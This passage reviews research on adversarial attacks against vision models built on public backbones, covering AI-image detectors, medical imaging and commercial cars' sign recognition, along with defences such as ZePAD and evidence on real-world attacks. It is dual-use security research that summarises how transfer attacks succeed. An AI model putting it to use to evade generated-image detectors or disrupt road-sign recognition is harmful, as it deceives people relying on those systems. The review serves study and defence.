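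Ban and Dong found that fine-tuning changes a network's early layers, which detect edges and textures, less than its later ones. They therefore looked for a single pattern that would disturb the early layers of a public backbone, without using any images from the tasks they meant to attack. Patterns aimed at the earliest layers worked best on fine-tuned models, while patterns aimed at the middle layers worked best on the original ImageNet data. This likely explains how fine-tuned models inherit the weaknesses that Zhang and colleagues found with universal perturbations.

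The table shows the average error rate on ten tasks after adding one such pattern to every test image.

| Backbone and pretraining method | Best earlier method | Ban and Dong's method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, SimCLRv2 | 59.34% | 72.20% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 69.28% | 77.80% |
| ViT-Base, masked image modelling | 77.69% | 95.30% |

These rates somewhat overstate the damage because they include images that the models would have misclassified anyway, and because Ban and Dong tested each pattern at four stages of its development and reported the best result. The perturbation budget was 0.05, or 12.75/255, which is larger than the usual 8/255. The averages also include cases where the attack mostly failed, such as the fine-tuned ResNet-101 on house numbers, which had an error rate of only 11.40%.

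### Detectors of generated images

Detectors that separate photographs from AI-generated images are a realistic target, because anyone trying to deceive them usually controls the image. Many recent detectors put a small trained head on a frozen public backbone. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) attacked three such detectors with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They used 1,000 photographs and 9,000 images from nine generators, and counted only images that the detector had classified correctly before the attack.

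The simple backbone-only attack from Arakelyan and colleagues succeeded on 50% of images with a CLIP backbone, 51% with Swin and 28% with DINOv2. Even a large change to an image's features may not change the answer if the head gives little weight to the features that changed. Musso and colleagues therefore trained their own stand-in for the unknown head on real and generated images, which raised the success rates to 100%, 99% and 56%. A full-knowledge attack reached 100%, 100% and 62%.

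They then took away more of the attacker's knowledge and repeated the attack on the CLIP detector.

| What the attacker knew or had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The backbone, the detector's training images and its data augmentation | 100% |
| The same, but only 100 real and 100 generated training images | 98.5% |
| The backbone and augmentation, but different training images | 85% |
| The backbone only, with different training images and unknown augmentation | 70% |
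| The training images and augmentation, but a Swin backbone instead of CLIP | about 56% |
| The training images and augmentation, but a DINOv2 backbone instead of CLIP | 31% |

Using the wrong backbone hurt the attack more than using the wrong training images. The comparison is limited because the different training images were still photographs and generated pictures. It also measures only what an attacker has to know, not whether CLIP's weaknesses come from its pretraining images or from how it learned from them.

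DINOv2 seemed much harder to attack. Attacks made on the other two backbones fooled the DINOv2 detector on only 8–10% of images, and Musso and colleagues suggest that its pretraining gives it more stable features. But their attack may have been too weak. Even with full knowledge of the detector, it succeeded on only 62% of images, which is unusually low for a network without adversarial training. It used PGD with at most 14 steps, and PGD has often missed adversarial examples that stronger attacks found. A test with AutoAttack would show how much of DINOv2's advantage is real.

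### Combining several backbones as a defence

If an attack depends on one backbone, a model that combines several may resist it. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, built such a defence, called ZePAD, from three ResNet-18 encoders ("encoder" is another word for backbone here). Two are public encoders that the defender fine-tunes adversarially. The defender trains the third on local, unaltered images. Each encoder has its own head, and ZePAD averages their predictions, giving more weight to confident ones. If mᵢ is the highest class probability from encoder i, its weight is proportional to

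mᵢ · exp(3(mᵢ − 0.5)).

An encoder that gives its top class a probability of 0.9 gets about ten times the weight of one that gives 0.4. The idea is that each encoder is most confident on the kind of input it was trained on, so the locally trained one should get the most weight on ordinary images and the adversarially trained ones on attacked images.

Lei and colleagues tested ZePAD at a budget of 10/255 against AdvEncoder, an attack on public encoders that doesn't require knowledge of the final task. In the table, the accuracy of undefended public encoders appears before each arrow and that of ZePAD after it. The public encoders were pretrained on CIFAR-10. The first two results columns average over 11 pretraining methods, and the last averages over ten pairs of encoders.

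| Task | No attack | Attacker knows one public encoder | Attacker knows both public encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.34% → 93.57% | 22.41% → 78.27% | 14.18% → 80.05% |
| STL10 (everyday objects and animals) | 82.63% → 82.51% | 52.03% → 73.13% | 39.07% → 75.64% |
| Animals | 88.52% → 98.14% | 54.22% → 88.46% | 41.49% → 86.80% |
| Traffic signs | 79.18% → 94.51% | 17.22% → 74.93% | 13.65% → 80.73% |
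| 20 ImageNet classes | 63.09% → 73.41% | 33.15% → 62.48% | 24.62% → 52.35% |
| House numbers | 66.41% → 94.59% | 13.11% → 86.97% | 14.44% → 89.10% |

The large gains on unattacked images probably come from the third encoder, which learns from the task's own images. They appear mainly on tasks where the public encoders did badly, such as house numbers, and disappear on CIFAR-10 and STL10. However, ZePAD has to run three encoders for every image, and its average accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images fell by 1.94 points in the test where the attacker knew both public encoders.

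Using several encoders helped even without adversarial training. In one experiment with animal pictures, a single public encoder had 35.46% accuracy under attack. Combining three ordinary encoders raised this to 59.40%, and adversarial fine-tuning raised it to 74.71%. Much of the attack's original success therefore depended on the target using only the encoder that the attacker knew.

ZePAD also did better than earlier defences. On STL10, with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet using the SimCLR method, it had 72.10% accuracy under Ban and Dong's perturbations, compared with 65.48% for Gen-AF, a 2024 defence for pretrained encoders. Without an attack, ZePAD scored 82.07% and Gen-AF scored 68.69%.

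In all these tests, though, the attacker lacked the locally trained encoder and did not tailor the attack to the combined system. Such results can change greatly under a tailored attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted and circumvented seven of them. ZePAD looks promising against attacks prepared in advance on a public backbone, but its robustness against an attacker with full knowledge is unknown.

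### Medical images

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, varied both the starting weights and the training data, so their study is especially useful for comparing the effects of the two. They trained networks to find diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, various conditions in chest X-rays, and cancer in images of lymph-node tissue. The attacker had no access to the target model or its outputs and made adversarial examples on a substitute model. The perturbation budget was equivalent to about 2.5/255.

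They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. Perfect ranking scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a score of 0 means the model ranks every pair in the wrong order.

The middle column of the table is the baseline for both comparisons. Its target and substitute models both started from random weights and trained on the same images. Each of the last two columns differs from it in one way. All the pairs have the same architecture.

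| Images | No attack, random start | Attack, random start, same training images | Attack, both start from ImageNet weights | Attack, different training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Lymph-node tissue | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Training the substitute on different images weakened the attack in all three fields. Starting both models from ImageNet weights made the attack much stronger on retina photographs and X-rays, and this effect was larger than that of using different training images. On lymph-node tissue, ImageNet weights made the attack weaker.

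Bortsova and colleagues noticed that the attack became stronger where pretraining had improved ordinary performance. ImageNet weights raised the AUC without an attack from 0.86 to 0.94 on retina photographs and from 0.75 to 0.78 on X-rays, but made no difference on tissue. They suggest that networks keep more of their ImageNet features when those features are useful for the new task, which makes two pretrained networks more alike. Three fields are too few to establish this, but on retina photographs the ImageNet effect also appeared when the two models had different architectures. The AUC under attack was then 0.24 when both models were pretrained and 0.55 when neither was. These models did not start from identical weights, so they probably shared features learned from ImageNet.

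The retina model was harder to attack when it started from ImageNet weights rather than random ones, unless the attacker's substitute model also started from ImageNet weights. Its AUC under attack was 0.80 when only the target used ImageNet weights, compared with 0.44 when both models started from random weights. Since ImageNet backbones are a standard choice in medical imaging, an attacker could easily guess that the target used one.

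A hospital that trains a model on its own private images may still be vulnerable to attack. Bortsova and colleagues simulated this by training target models on about 3,900 retina photographs and the attacker's substitute models on ten times as many different ones. When both models started from ImageNet weights, the attack lowered the target's AUC from 0.88 to 0.13. When both started from random weights, the attack lowered the AUC only from 0.61 to 0.60, but a model with an AUC of 0.61 would be of little use in a clinic.

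These experiments measure how closely an attacker's model has to resemble the target, not dataset bias. The researchers split each dataset at random, so both halves should have had the same biases. An attacker with full knowledge of the target might well succeed in every case.

The researchers recommend that developers of security-critical medical systems disclose less about their designs and rely less on public data and standard pretrained networks, as long as performance does not suffer much. These measures would make transferred attacks harder but would not make the model itself more robust, so they also recommend explicit defences. They found that transferred attacks often became visible before reaching full strength, and concluded that medical systems may not be very easy to attack without access to the model.

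Healthcare offers strong motives for such attacks. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson et al., 2018) points to medical billing fraud and to the possibility that algorithms will one day decide whether a drug trial has succeeded. Bortsova and colleagues cite an estimate that fraud and error consume 6.19% of global health spending, or about $455 billion based on 2013 figures. The attacker might be a clinic or company with legitimate access to the images, which would not need to break into a system.

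The technical conditions may also favour an attacker. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks in ophthalmology, summarises several reasons that Finlayson and colleagues gave. Clinics take images in a highly standardised way, so an attack does not have to survive changes in lighting or position. Experts often disagree about borderline cases, which makes a wrong answer harder to notice. Most published systems also share a basic architecture.

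### Traffic signs

Commercial cars are a more realistic test, because researchers have no access to the networks inside them. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent models from popular brands in the United States. They used three attack methods from earlier papers to make printed stickers, which they hoped would hide STOP signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from the cars. They designed the stickers to fool two public object detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. The stickers are clearly visible, so these tests concern a broader weakness than adversarial fragility in the strict sense.

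Because not every car recognises both kinds of sign, the team tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and public detector. They drove past each altered sign three times. The car recognised the sign every time in 28 combinations and missed it every time in the other two, which both involved the same car and the STOP sign. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers.

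The laboratory results also predicted poorly which attack would work. The method with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed against all four cars, although its developers had reported success against an unnamed commercial car. A method with a published rate of 18.9% produced one of the two successes.

Wang and colleagues found a memory feature that may explain some of the failures. After detecting a sign for one second, three of the cars kept it in memory for at least a minute, until they had passed its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. If there are ten such moments and a sticker works at each with an independent probability of 90%, the sign stays hidden only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). When the team accounted for this memory, some attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% dropped to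 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

The memory helps an attacker who wants a car to see a sign that isn't there, because the car has to make the mistake only once. If a false sign had a 10% chance of fooling the car on each of ten independent tries, it would succeed about 65% of the time. The team did not test false signs on the commercial cars.

Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed. One of the four cars did not remember STOP signs, yet all six attacks on it failed. The car that missed the altered STOP signs did have a memory. The attacks may have failed mainly because the cars' networks differ too much from the public detectors. Since the manufacturers keep their training data and backbones secret, the tests can't show which differences mattered or why one car was vulnerable.

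The two successes still show a flaw in a product on sale, and the team reported it to the manufacturer. But the team drove at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in sunny weather, and tested whether the car displayed the sign to its driver. A driver watching the road can still see a STOP sign with stickers on it. The danger would be greater in a car that stops or adjusts its speed automatically.

### How often real attackers use such methods

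There is little sign that attackers outside research use gradient-based attacks. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, a team from universities and industry, could not identify a real attacker who had computed gradients to craft an attack, and that they summed up their view as "Real attackers don't compute gradients". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites the same team for the lack of concrete evidence that anyone has evaded intrusion detection with gradient-based attacks, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

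In network security, attackers have practical reasons to use methods other than gradient-based attacks. They can't normally see the gradients of a deployed detector, and its owner does not let outsiders query it. The measurements that describe network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely the way they could change pixels in an image. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* describes simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as more practical.

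An attacker can exploit a model's fragility without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the most effective ones. Gradients make this search more efficient by showing which parts of the file matter most. A lack of gradient attacks is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it might seem.

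If a company builds its model on a public backbone, an attacker who can't see the model can still download the backbone and compute gradients on it. This is a particular concern for detectors of generated images, because the attacker controls the input and may have a strong motive to deceive. It matters less for a network intrusion detector that its owner has trained from scratch on private data.

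So far, there is little evidence of actual harm. The attacks on public backbones, medical networks and image detectors all fooled models that researchers had built or downloaded for the purpose. The missed STOP signs were a failure in a commercial product, but they occurred under test conditions and caused no accident. Some background risks are real. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries, although this isn't evidence that anyone had altered the images.

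Upcoding, in which healthcare providers choose combinations of billing codes that bring higher payments, may be the closest real practice to an adversarial attack. Finlayson and colleagues argue that it could already count as such an attack against the algorithms that decide reimbursements. Upcoding is a documented form of fraud, but it doesn't require gradients or changes to images.

None of these studies documents an imperceptible change to an image harming someone outside a laboratory. Such cases could go undetected, because the altered image looks normal and a victim may never compare it with the original.
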